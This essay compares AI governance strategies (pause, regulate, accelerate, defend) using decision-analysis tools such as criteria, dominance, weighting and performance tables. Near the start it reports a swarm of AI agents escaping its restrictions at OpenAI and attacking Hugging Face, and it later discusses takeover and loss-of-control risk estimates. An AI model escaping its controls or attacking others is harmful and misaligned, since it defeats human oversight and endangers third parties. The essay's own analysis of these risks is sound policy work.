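# Comparing AI strategies when the actors want different things

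## The four options, their supporters and their goals

Governments, AI companies and campaigners disagree about how fast artificial intelligence should develop and who should decide. Most of their proposals are versions of four options: pause the training of stronger systems, regulate AI, accelerate its development, or leave it largely free and build defences against its dangers. An option here is a course of action open to a named decision-maker, described in enough detail to estimate its results. An actor is a person, company, state or group whose goals count in the comparison.

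Two developments made the choice urgent in 2026. AI systems began to do more of the work of building their own successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. And in July a swarm of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped its restrictions at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic, gave these two developments as his reasons for wanting slower progress. He acknowledged that the attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but he feared that within 6–12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet.

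### Pause

A pause halts the training of AI systems above a set level of capability or computing power, for a fixed or open-ended period. Training is the process that produces a model. People can keep using finished models during a pause, so they need not lose what AI already does for them.

Its supporters argue that a mistake at the frontier, the leading edge of AI capability, may be impossible to undo, and that nobody can tell in advance which step will be the mistake. Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the situation to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. A driver who cannot see the edge has to stop, because slowing from 90 kilometres per hour to 50 would not make him safe. US senator Bernie Sanders (2026), in *Pause AI Development NOW*, adds that an AI beyond human control would be a problem for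 all humanity, whichever country built it. Andrea Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, wants governments to ban superintelligence, AI that far surpasses the best human minds in almost every field, without waiting for another warning. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist, has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10–20%, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Even a 10% chance would be an extraordinary risk to take to get a technology sooner.

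Campaigners now ask for much longer pauses than they once did. In March 2023, more than 1,000 researchers and technology experts asked for six months. In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed about ten years. Two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explained the plan in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. Chipmakers would switch from chips that can train new frontier models to "inference-only" chips, which are meant for running finished models. The new chips would restrict certain operations that training needs, and their designers could also make them run only approved models. The researchers think governments could enforce this because frontier training takes enormous data centres and a few firms have near-monopolies in the chip supply chain.

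The option also has political backing, but not yet a majority in any legislature that could impose it. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, gathered over 50,000 signatures for a moratorium on superintelligence from a coalition that the AI Safety Newsletter described as bipartisan. In November 2026, Representative Yassamin Ansari urged Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, and said it could not wait until 2027.

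### Regulate

Regulation lets development continue under binding duties such as licences, audits and liability. The argument for it starts from competition between labs. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that by July the leading labs were coming to agree that progress might soon have to slow, but none could risk slowing down alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, every lab may prefer that all of them slow down, but a lab that does so by itself loses ground. Binding duties remove that disadvantage because they apply to every lab.

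Supporters also worry that politics moves too slowly. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello while an army cuts down his forest. If legislators need years to act, they have to start before the danger is obvious to everyone.

In July, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Fortune, 2026), and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. They did not ask for a stop or a pause, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. A signatory could later favour using the tools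 to slow progress a little or a lot.

Amodei's September essay went further, proposing that every frontier company admit embedded evaluators (outside inspectors with the access of an employee), that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. His essay of 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), turned these proposals into an outline for legislation covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and control of the overall pace. He would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one and give the US government power to halt development temporarily, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Because this regulation could include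 a pause, the boundary between the two options is not sharp.

Existing law requires less. The European Union's AI Act makes providers of general-purpose models with systemic risks assess and reduce those risks, test their models against attack, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* points out that none of these laws limits how quickly models can improve themselves. In September, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) described Congress as divided and significant safety legislation as unlikely before a major incident. The Business Times reports that sweeping Democratic victories in the November midterm elections have since improved the odds of such legislation.

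### Accelerate

Accelerating AI means removing barriers to its development and subsidising it, either for its benefits or for a national lead. President Trump supports this for the national lead. Two days after Amodei and other executives asked the industry to slow down, he told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). By this reasoning, slowing down at home gives the advantage to any rival that doesn't, and the rival Trump has in mind is China. Garekar attributes Trump's preference for minimal regulation to the same competition.

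The most moving version of the argument from benefits is in Amodei's September essay, although he draws a different conclusion from it. He believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5–10 years. His own father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure only a few years later. A year's delay can determine whether people in that position get treatment.

Townhall's November 2026 column *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* makes a concrete proposal for acceleration. Every frontier developer would commit at least 75% of its computing power to serving businesses, researchers and the public, and the Genesis Mission, a federal programme for AI in science, would be directed towards curing cancer before Trump's term ends. Developers have already committed $2.4 billion worth of computing to the programme. The column also urges the labs to stop racing towards recursive self-improvement,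 so it favours speeding up the use of AI while slowing down one route to stronger AI. "Accelerate" can mean speeding up either the use of AI or the development of stronger AI, and the two may compete for the same chips.

Trump's officials have sometimes restricted AI models, even though his declared aim is acceleration. Export controls forced Anthropic to suspend two of its models for several weeks in 2026, and after a government review OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers, as Fortune reported.

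### Defend

The defend option leaves AI development largely free while building protections, such as cyber and biological defences, against its dangers. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave the option its best-known form in a 2023 essay, *My techno-optimism*. He called it "d/acc", for defensive acceleration, and proposed speeding up technologies that favour defence relative to those that favour attack. Buterin was as worried about concentrated power as about catastrophe. He argued that a society that is easy to defend has less need of a central authority to watch everyone, and so can be both safe and free.

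Defences are also attractive because secure software resists an attacker's AI whoever trained it, whereas a pause fails if one capable developer ignores it. People who prefer other options accept part of the case for defences. Amodei expects AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. OpenAI gives cyber defence as one of its reasons to keep building smarter models, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*.

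The weak point of this option is that it depends on protection keeping up with attack while AI speeds up both. On 30 November, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had helped to develop a new algorithm related to lattice-based cryptography, which underlies two major standards for protecting data against future quantum computers. The result lowered the company's long-term confidence in aspects of those standards, though Anthropic and independent cryptographers agreed that it posed no practical threat to current systems. If defenders find such a weakness first, they have time to replace the standard, but if attackers find it first, they can read the data it protects.

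The current US policy closest to Defend is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump, who prefers to call AI "super intelligence", signed it on 29 September with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), so it falls outside Regulate. The companies agreed to maintain internal controls, an internal safety team, independent audits or evaluations, and a board committee that follows up the findings, according to IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap*. In December they agreed on deadlines of 31 December 2026 for safety teams, outside auditors and a roadmap for technical controls on cyber and biological risks, and 31 January 2027 for minimum standards for those controls (TNOnline, *EUA*). The accord only loosely resembles Buterin's idea, because its controls are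 internal to six companies and he wanted protection that would hold against anyone.

### Best for what, and for whom

The supporters of the four options have at least five goals. Häggström's first priority is avoiding extinction. The Townhall columnist wants early medical and economic benefits, and Trump wants a national lead. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wants power to be spread out. He warns in The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that a single person or company with an extraordinarily powerful AI could impose its worldview on everyone else. The fifth goal is public control, meaning that people and their institutions continue to decide how society uses AI. Amodei says one benefit of a slower pace is time for public deliberation. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argue that people could lose control of even a perfectly obedient system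 if nobody understood it.

Most actors hold several of these goals but rank them differently. Amodei wants cures for disease, safety and an American lead in AI. He supports three bills to tighten export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. One would ban sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China for 18 months.

Which of the four options is best depends on the goal, as the ten-year pause shows. For someone who wants to avoid extinction, it may be the strongest option because it allows the most time. For someone who wants early cures, its value depends on how many today's models can deliver, because the pause leaves those models running but withholds their successors. It might preserve an American lead if it also binds China, but that lead could vanish if China evades it. The pause would help spread power by stopping any one company from pulling far ahead, but it would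 also give a great deal of power to whoever approves models for the new chips.

An option can also be better for some people than for others. A patient with five years to live and a healthy child have different stakes in a ten-year delay, even if both value life equally. So do an Anthropic shareholder and the owner of a company that trains no models.

People can support the same measure for different reasons. Amodei and the Townhall columnist both favour embedded evaluators, but Amodei wants them to check that a company keeps its safety commitments, while the columnist wants them to check that it spends enough of its computing power on serving people. The columnist also likes the accord because it avoids a stall that would let China catch up. If the evaluators found that a lab kept its safety commitments but used most of its chips to train new models, Amodei might well be satisfied, but the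 columnist would not.

Amodei and Häggström, by contrast, both fear that recursive self-improvement will move faster than humans can control, but they support different options. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and asks for regulation that slows development, while Häggström wants development to stop. When Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors, Häggström wrote that the offer was so inadequate that it almost left him speechless.

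### Disagreements over facts, values and interests

People who back different options may disagree about how the world works, what matters, or who should gain. Evidence can help with the first kind of disagreement, but less with the other two.

Disagreements over facts are about how dangerous AI is and what each option would do about it. Hinton's estimate and Amodei's worry about the next 6–12 months are factual claims. So is Trump's reply, reported in *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (Duster, 2026), that "negative forces" are predicting things that will not happen. Much of the quarrel between Amodei and Häggström is also factual. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it ceased to believe that AI can be built safely, so strong enough evidence against that belief should move him to Häggström's side.

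People who disagree over values disagree about how much to give up to avoid a given risk. Two people may agree that the chance of extinction is 10%, but one would give up a decade of medical progress to remove that risk and the other would refuse to give up two years. They won't find out which of them is right by testing an AI system, although better forecasts may show that the choice is easier than they thought.

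Interests concern who gains and who loses. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* connects the gap between Anthropic's own 14 days and the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends to pressure from investors. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* is more critical. It notes that nobody outside Anthropic can verify the company's other concession, a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model, and that Anthropic announced the delay eleven days after its shares began trading. The shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The rise is weak evidence of a motive because, as *Same Song, New Ticker* also notes, index funds had to buy the stock that day. States have interests too. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest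 Test* quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, which described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China and protect an American monopoly.

Garekar reports that Trump and his allies call the warnings about AI overblown or self-serving. These are separate charges, because people who warn of a danger can be serving their own interests even if the danger is real. A company that profits from a rule may still be right that the rule is needed, though its interest is a reason to look for evidence from someone else.

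### The basic terms and the order of work

This comparison uses terms from decision analysis, the study of how to make hard choices systematically. A criterion is one respect in which people judge options, with a stated measure. "The probability of human extinction by a given year" is specific enough to be a criterion, while "safety" is too vague. A performance table shows how each option does on each criterion, before anyone weights the criteria by importance.

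One option dominates another when it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Suppose two versions of Anthropic's six-week delay differ only in that outsiders can verify one of them. If verification has no drawbacks, the verifiable version dominates, and nobody who cares about any of the criteria has a reason to prefer the other. If verification exposes trade secrets, neither version dominates, because someone now has to weigh the lost secrecy against the added trust. Dominance is the least controversial test, but it will seldom settle a choice between options as different as a ten-year pause and a subsidy.

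When no option dominates the others, choosing between them requires trade-offs. An exchange rate is how much of one outcome a person would give up for a unit of another. Amodei writes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capability could greatly reduce the risk, but he doesn't put a number on the reduction. To use invented numbers, suppose a two-year delay would cut the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 5%. People who accept the delay implicitly value each percentage point of risk reduction at 4.8 months of delay or more, and people who refuse it value each point at less, even if they have never thought in such terms.

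A weight measures how much a move from the worst to the best result on one criterion counts relative to the same move on another, so every set of weights implies exchange rates between criteria. Weights also depend on the range of results on offer. If all four options would bring a cancer cure in the same year, even a patient could reasonably give the date of the cure no weight in this choice. Some people refuse to trade at all. The Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI has declared it would forgo superintelligence altogether if it meant giving up human control of the future. Taken literally, this means that no benefit could make up for that loss. Philosophers call outcomes incommensurable when no common scale of value measures them both.

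The comparison proceeds in this order:

1. Describe each option precisely, and choose the criteria.
2. Predict how each option does on each criterion when experts disagree about the facts, a task for which the research group Convergence Analysis has compared AI strategies.
3. Try to convert all the results into one unit, such as money.
4. Where that fails, weight the criteria and add up the scores.
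5. Deal separately with outcomes that resist any common scale.
6. Combine the judgements of actors whose goals differ.
7. Look for measures that those actors can accept for their own separate reasons.

The four-option example applies these steps to an invented performance table for pause, regulate, defend and accelerate. The figures are not forecasts and do not support any option over the others.

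## Defining the options and choosing the criteria

"Pause AI" can mean a six-week delay at one company or a worldwide halt for ten years. "Regulate", "accelerate" and "defend" are equally vague. Nobody can estimate what an option would achieve until they know who would act, what would happen otherwise, how long to follow the results and how likely the plan is to work.

### Specifying an option

An option has to be something that a particular actor or group of actors can carry out. Anthropic can pause its own training but not OpenAI's, and the US government can stop training on American soil but not in China. The ten-year pause that Fithian and Holliday describe needs the cooperation of several governments and the few firms that dominate the chip supply chain. These are all pauses, but their results would be very different.

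The choice of decision-maker also determines what counts as uncertain. Congress doesn't have to forecast whether it will ban large training runs, because that is its own choice. A campaign group deciding which bill to promote does need a forecast, and may sensibly prefer a weaker bill that will probably pass. That reasoning is risky for legislators, because if each of them rejects a pause that they expect the others to vote against, they may defeat a bill that most of them wanted.

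Results also need a baseline, which is what would happen if the decision-maker did nothing new. The baseline can change even if the decision-maker does nothing. If California were choosing today, its baseline would include the deadlines in the White House accord and some chance that the new Congress passes a federal safety law. If the baseline left these out, a new state law would get credit for improvements that would have happened anyway.

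A long pause can look good or bad depending on how many years the comparison covers. A five-year comparison counts at most five years of delayed benefits from a ten-year pause, and leaves out any disaster that follows the return to training. A 20-year comparison includes the whole delay and ten years of renewed development. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, favour a worldwide halt that could last for decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that tries to prevent extinction from AI. They leave largely open how development would resume, and list as one of the halt's drawbacks that it is not a complete strategy.

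They also recognise that governments currently lack the political will for a halt. They therefore mainly ask for an "off switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI projects worldwide. Governments could build it now and decide later whether to use it, so building it and using it are separate options with separate chances of adoption. A government that doubts AI will escape human control might still want the switch to protect against terrorists.

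A law can also pass and then fail in practice. Amodei's waiting period of 60 to 90 days would do little if nobody could tell when a lab had started using a model to build its successor. So the description of an option should cover how inspectors would detect a breach and what would happen to the offender.

Some plans keep part of their value when they partly fail. If a defence programme protects half of a country's hospitals against cyberattack, those hospitals are safer. A pause may not work this way, because if every developer except one stops, that developer may take the lead, and it may be the least careful. Supporters of a pause can reply that a lone developer would progress more slowly, especially if the others controlled the supply of chips. How much a partial pause achieves depends on who stays out and what hardware they already have.

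Partial success can be a problem for defences too, because an attacker needs only one gap. Barnett and Scher are pessimistic about Buterin's defensive acceleration because some new technologies, such as biological weapons, seem much easier to attack with than to defend against. If they are right, excellent cyber defences combined with poor biological ones could leave the total risk almost unchanged.

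### Ideal and realistic versions

An easy way to win a comparison is to describe one's own option as it would work in theory and the rival as it would work in practice. Invented numbers, separate from the four-option example, show how much difference this can make.

Suppose a pause would leave a 1% chance of catastrophe if everyone complied and a 13% chance if it collapsed, while regulation would leave a 4% chance if governments enforced it and a 10% chance if they didn't. If each plan has an even chance of working, the overall chance of catastrophe averages 7% under either plan.

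A supporter of the pause compares a pause that works (1%) with realistic regulation (7%) and finds the pause far safer. A supporter of regulation compares enforced regulation (4%) with a realistic pause (7%) and finds regulation safer. Both do the arithmetic correctly, but they reach opposite conclusions because each compares a successful version of their own plan with a realistic version of the other. The realistic versions tie at 7%, although the pause is the bigger gamble.

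Comparing the ideal version of each plan would be even-handed, but it would favour whichever plan is best when carried out as intended. The pause would win by three percentage points, despite having a 50% chance of collapsing.

Amodei calls a pause infeasible, but one part of his plan also needs an agreement between democratic and authoritarian governments. A fair comparison would discount both proposals for the chance that those governments never agree. It would also credit Amodei's plan with whatever the embedded evaluators and the limits on democratic countries' labs could achieve without an agreement.

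### Turning goals into criteria

The decision analyst Ralph Keeney argues that people should work out what they want before they look at the options, an approach he calls value-focused thinking. In *Creativity in Decision Making with Value-Focused Thinking*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, he says people usually identify the alternatives first and only then consider how to judge them, which he calls "alternative-focused thinking."

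His advice suits AI policy because most people come to the subject with a favourite option. Someone who already wants to accelerate will easily think of criteria on which acceleration does well. Starting from goals makes it harder to choose criteria that suit a favourite, and it can also reveal options nobody had listed. For example, the Townhall columnist who wanted cures for cancer ended up with a plan that fits none of the four options neatly.

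An analyst can find the criteria by asking each actor what they want and then repeatedly asking why. A campaigner may want audits because audits catch dangerous models, and want to catch dangerous models because those models could kill people. Preventing those deaths matters for its own sake, so it is a candidate criterion, while audits are a means to it. Barnett and Scher likewise judge strategies by the risk of catastrophe, and treat racing between developers as a factor that makes catastrophe more likely.

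If you keep asking why an objective matters, you can end up with one too broad to use as a criterion. A chapter-by-chapter summary of Keeney's book *Value-Focused Thinking* gives the example of choosing what to eat for dinner. Quality of life is what ultimately matters, but the choice of dinner has little effect on it. "Human flourishing" has the same problem as a criterion for AI policy, because almost anything could raise or lower it.

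The list should then cover every actor's goal. An actor whose goal is missing has no reason to accept the result, and even a decision-maker with no opponents tends to leave out criteria. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) cite research by Nutt, who found that organisations decide better with a wider set of criteria and that firms often use too few. People who see a fuller list rate the criteria they had missed about as highly as the ones they had written down. Asking Trump's officials, Häggström and Altman for their criteria would therefore be useful even to someone who agrees with none of them.

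A longer list of criteria also rules out some simpler methods. *Policy on a Spectrum* (Tiell and Pesce Ares, 2024) places technology policies on lines between two competing values, such as collecting only relevant data and collecting everything possible. This makes a single trade-off easy to see. But a line from safety to speed has no place for a policy that improves both, and it can't show who ends up with power.

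The opposite mistake is to count something twice. Suppose a table has one criterion for the chance of catastrophe and another for the number of AI models that criminals steal. If theft matters only because it makes catastrophe more likely, an option that prevents theft gets credit twice for the same improvement. Dropping the theft criterion and including the effect of theft in the estimated chance of catastrophe fixes this.

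It is harder to tell whether the spread of power and public control overlap. Someone who wants power spread out only so that voters stay in charge should count just one of them. Others, who object to a single dominant company even if it obeys every law, have reason to count both. Catastrophe also needs a careful definition to avoid double counting. If it includes a permanent dictatorship, as it does for Barnett and Scher, it already covers part of what people fear from concentrated power.

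### Choosing the measures

*Selecting Attributes to Measure the Achievement of Objectives* (2005) lists five properties of a good measure: it should be unambiguous, comprehensive, direct, operational and understandable. The paper also distinguishes natural, proxy and constructed measures. A natural measure directly measures the thing itself, such as years of delay. A proxy measures something related that is easier to observe. A constructed measure is a scale designed for the purpose, such as a panel's rating from 0 to 10.

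Choosing a natural measure involves a value judgement, even though natural measures look the most objective. Keeney illustrates this with the goal of minimising loss of life. An analyst could count deaths, which treats a child and a 90-year-old alike, or years of life lost, which gives the child far more weight. The two counts could rank AI policies differently if one policy brought forward treatments for old people and another prevented accidents among the young.

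Proxies are risky because people can improve the number without getting closer to the goal. For example, the share of frontier computing power outside the three largest developers is a proxy for the spread of power. Suppose the three largest hold 40%, 30% and 20%, and everyone else holds 10%. If the largest splits into two equal companies with the same owner, the share outside the top three rises from 10% to 30%, although nobody new has gained power. To prevent this, the measure would have to treat companies with a common owner as one developer.

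Public control has no obvious natural measure. An analyst could count public hearings, but a government might hold dozens and ignore them all. A panel's rating can take into account whether the hearings changed anything, but it depends on who sits on the panel, and members who like an option may inflate its ratings on every criterion. An average can also hide disagreement. If five members give an option 10 and five give it 0, it averages 5, the same as an option that all ten rate 5.

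Panels are more useful when their rating scale has a written description. For example, a 10 might mean that elected bodies can change or stop any major use of AI, and a 0 that developers decide everything themselves. Publishing the individual ratings would show any disagreement among the panel's members. Even then, a step on the scale is a less definite unit than a year, because nobody can be sure that the panel regards the move from 0 to 3 as equal to the move from 3 to 6.

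### What earlier comparisons counted

The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) sets out five options for the law that became the AI Act:

- Option 1: a voluntary label for AI systems that meet certain requirements.
- Option 2: separate rules for particular sectors.
- Option 3: binding requirements for high-risk applications only.
- Option 3+: the same as 3, with voluntary codes of conduct for other applications.
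- Option 4: binding requirements for all AI applications.

The Commission asked how well each option would achieve four objectives: safe AI that respects fundamental rights, legal certainty for investors, better enforcement, and a single market without conflicting national rules. It also judged the options on efficiency, coherence with other EU policies, and proportionality, meaning whether an option went further than necessary. Scores ranged from 0, meaning no improvement on a baseline without a specific EU law on AI, to three plus signs. The Commission made this assessment before ChatGPT was released, and it was not choosing between a pause and a race.

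Option 4 did better than option 3+ on safety and rights and on enforcement because it covered every AI application. The European Commission still preferred 3+, accepting less protection to avoid imposing costs on the many applications that pose little risk. It estimated that only 5–15% of applications were high-risk and that complying with the requirements for those would cost €100–500 million by 2025. Industry and public authorities agreed with limiting the duties to high-risk applications, but the Commission acknowledged that citizens and civil society were more likely to disagree.

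The assessment also shows how easily double counting happens. Option 4 lost on both efficiency and proportionality because it burdened low-risk applications for little benefit. The EU treaties require the Commission to consider proportionality, but a comparison that adds up scores should use legal requirements at the start to filter out unlawful options. If proportionality is also scored as a criterion, the same burden lowers the total twice.

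Barnett and Scher judge their scenarios by one goal, avoiding catastrophe. They divide catastrophe into four risks: loss of control, in which AI disempowers humanity; misuse, for example by terrorists; war between great powers; and lock-in, in which something like a global dictatorship becomes permanent. Besides the halt, they rate a US national project that races to build superintelligence and control AI worldwide, a light-touch world much like the present one, and a world in which states hold back each other's AI by threatening sabotage.

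| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

The halt dominates all three alternatives on these four criteria, but the table has no column for benefits. Barnett and Scher mention slow benefits as a drawback of the halt and fast economic benefits as an advantage of the light touch, without rating either. If they had rated benefits too, the halt would no longer dominate the light touch. The omission makes no difference to readers who care only about avoiding catastrophe, but Amodei and the Townhall columnist would want benefits included.

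The ratings may also compare an idealized halt with a more realistic national project. They follow from the scenario descriptions, and the world manages to coordinate in the description of the halt, while the description of the national project emphasizes what could go wrong, including sabotage and the loss of its technical lead. "Difficult to implement" appears among the halt's drawbacks, but a halt that half the world ignored would hardly deserve three "low" ratings. None of the scenarios quite matches Regulate, so a supporter of licences and audits would have to add a row before using the table.

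### Scoring the text of policies

Governments have proposed so many AI laws that researchers have begun to automate the comparison. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that scores the text of a policy on five attributes: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy. Each attribute has a rubric of six or seven items whose weights add up to 100%. For example, testing and evaluation counts for 25% of the safety and security score, and whistleblower protection counts for 10%.

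The tool cuts a document into overlapping passages of 200 words. An embedding model turns text into lists of numbers, giving similar numbers to passages with similar meanings. The tool uses these numbers to compare every passage with the definitions of all 31 rubric items. For each item it keeps the score of the closest passage, so that one relevant clause in a long law still counts, but this means a single stray passage can raise the score.

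Carvão and colleagues interviewed 24 experts about the rubrics, but the experts found the weights too abstract to criticise as numbers. The team set the weights itself, using the interviews and the contents of 91 model policies. For example, the experts thought incident reporting was important, so the team gave it more weight than the policies alone suggested. The team doesn't claim that its weights are neutral, and it published the code so that others can change the weights.

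When the team ran the tool on the 91 model policies, 73 scored highest on the attribute the team had filed them under. This is weak support for the tool, because the same policies had helped shape the rubrics. A more independent test used 883 American government documents from AGORA, a database at Georgetown University. The tool and two commercial language models, GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5, put similar numbers of documents under antitrust, civil and human rights, and industrial policy. Their counts differed mainly for safety and national security. The similar totals are encouraging, but the three may still have sorted individual documents differently.

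Safety and national security are hard to separate because both rubrics include cybersecurity. The 20 model policies filed under safety averaged 53.3 on safety and 54.7 on national security. The researchers regard this overlap as a real feature of AI policy, since protection against hackers serves both purposes. Counting cybersecurity under both is reasonable for describing a law, but adding up the five scores to rank laws would count it twice.

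Carvão and colleagues also asked six commercial language models to do the scoring with the same rubrics. The models tended to concentrate their scores on a law's main theme. For the EU's Digital Markets Act, which limits the power of large online platforms, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Thinking gave 100 for antitrust and almost nothing for industrial policy, while the researchers' tool gave 50.31 and 39.24. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 spread their scores more widely. The team concluded that commercial models are better for exploring policies than for formal scoring, although it tested only one prompt. Even so, the online prototype of the tool uses commercial models for its scores.

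The team's own method may have the opposite fault. It gave the AI section of a US defence act 49.29 for antitrust, almost as much as it gave the Digital Markets Act, though one would expect a much bigger gap between a defence act and a competition law. As the researchers acknowledge, embedding models tend to squeeze scores towards the middle of the range, so some of the breadth they found may come from the method.

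Even with better scoring, the tool's main limit would remain: it measures how much a law emphasizes a criterion, not the law's effect. A passage that requires audits and one that exempts companies from them are both about audits, so the tool can't distinguish them. A law that abolished every safety test might score well on testing. Several experts also warned that a law's effect depends on funding and enforcement. The scores can help an analyst find laws that deal with a criterion, but a performance table needs estimates of what those laws would do.

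### The four-option example

The results in the four-option example are invented. Each figure is assumed to describe a realistic version of the option and to include the chance that the option fails.

| Option | Chance of catastrophe in 20 years | Delay of benefits | Share of frontier computing power outside the three largest developers | Panel rating of public control (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
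| Pause | 2% | 10 years | 15% | 6 |
| Regulate | 6% | 7 years | 0% | 10 |
| Defend | 9% | 4 years | 50% | 0 |
| Accelerate | 12% | 0 years | 30% | 3 |

The example leaves out a national lead, the goal Trump puts first. The omission keeps the table small but would be serious in a real comparison. If the criterion were added, it would have to name a nation, because an American lead is a loss to China.

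Percentages, years and panel ratings don't add up, and low numbers are good in the first two columns but bad in the others. Rescaling deals with both problems. On each criterion the worst option gets 0, the best gets 100, and the others get a score in proportion to how far they are from the worst:

score = 100 × (distance from the worst result) ÷ (distance between the worst and best results)

The chance of catastrophe under regulate is 6%, which is 6 percentage points better than the worst result of 12%. The worst and best results are 10 points apart, so regulate scores 60. The pause leaves 15% of computing power outside the three largest developers. Results on this criterion range from 0% to 50%, so the pause scores 30.

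| Option | Catastrophe avoided | Early benefits | Spread of power | Public control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | 100 | 0 | 30 | 60 |
| Regulate | 60 | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| Defend | 30 | 60 | 100 | 0 |
| Accelerate | 0 | 100 | 60 | 30 |

These scores are relative to the four options, so the pause gets 100 for avoiding catastrophe despite a remaining 2% chance, and accelerate gets 0 even though catastrophe is still unlikely. A score of 60 means something different in each column: for regulate it is a 6-percentage-point cut in the chance of catastrophe, and for defend it is benefits arriving six years sooner. The weights determine how much those two improvements count relative to each other. The formula also assumes that equal steps within a column matter equally, so cutting the chance of catastrophe from 12% to 11% counts as much as cutting it from 3% to 2%.

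No option dominates another, because each is the best of the four on one criterion. That depends on keeping all four criteria. If the table had only catastrophe and public control, pause and regulate would each dominate both defend and accelerate, and if it had only early benefits and spread of power, the reverse would be true. Someone who wanted a particular result could get it by leaving out two columns, without changing any figures.

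## Predicting results when experts disagree about the facts

The invented table gives each option a single chance of catastrophe, but experts disagree widely about such numbers. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) uses an example with a 75% chance of AI takeover if companies go through the most dangerous period of development at full speed. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) lists lower estimates alongside it: a 25% chance of takeover by 2100 from the forecasting group Samotsvety, and medians of 5–10% from surveys of AI researchers. These estimates don't all cover the same event or period, so averaging them would not give a sensible forecast.

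### Keeping forecasts apart from values

When an expert says that a pause would be a disaster, listeners can't tell whether her claim rests on her forecast or her values. She may expect developers to evade the pause, or she may think a pause isn't worth ten years without new medicines.

Mixing the two also distorts the numbers. Suppose an expert believes the chance of catastrophe is 5% but reports 10% to be on the safe side. A cautious government then adds its own safety margin to a figure that already contains one. A government willing to take more risk can't remove the margin, because it doesn't know the margin is there. The expert should report 5% and leave the caution to whoever makes the decision.

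One remedy is to make forecasts conditional, such as "If safety research is hard, licensing would leave an X% chance of catastrophe." An expert can fill in X without believing that safety research is hard. Häggström and Amodei might choose the same X and still disagree about how hard safety research is. That would be progress, because they would know which question divides them.

The next step is to find out which disagreements would change the ranking of the options. Suppose a pause ranked first whether a rival needed six months or two years to catch up. Decision-makers would then not need to settle how fast the rival is. If the ranking instead changed at 14 months, the rival's speed would be worth studying closely.

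### Which strategy suits which future

In December 2024, Martin, Bullock and Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis published a comparison that works this way. It covers three strategies:

- **Cooperative development:** Several developers build AI and defences against it, with as much regulation as the situation requires, and nobody tries to dominate the others. This overlaps with Defend and Regulate, and Buterin's defensive acceleration is one version of it.
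- **Strategic advantage:** One country or a small alliance tries to build advanced AI first, with its government closely involved. This shares Trump's goal of a national lead but needs far more state control than he favours.
- **Global moratorium:** Governments jointly halt or greatly slow development above a set level of capability, and may allow it to resume later. This is a version of Pause.

The researchers asked how the best choice depends on two unknowns: how hard it is to make AI pursue the goals its developers intend (alignment), and how soon AI powerful enough to reshape the economy and society (transformative AI) will arrive.

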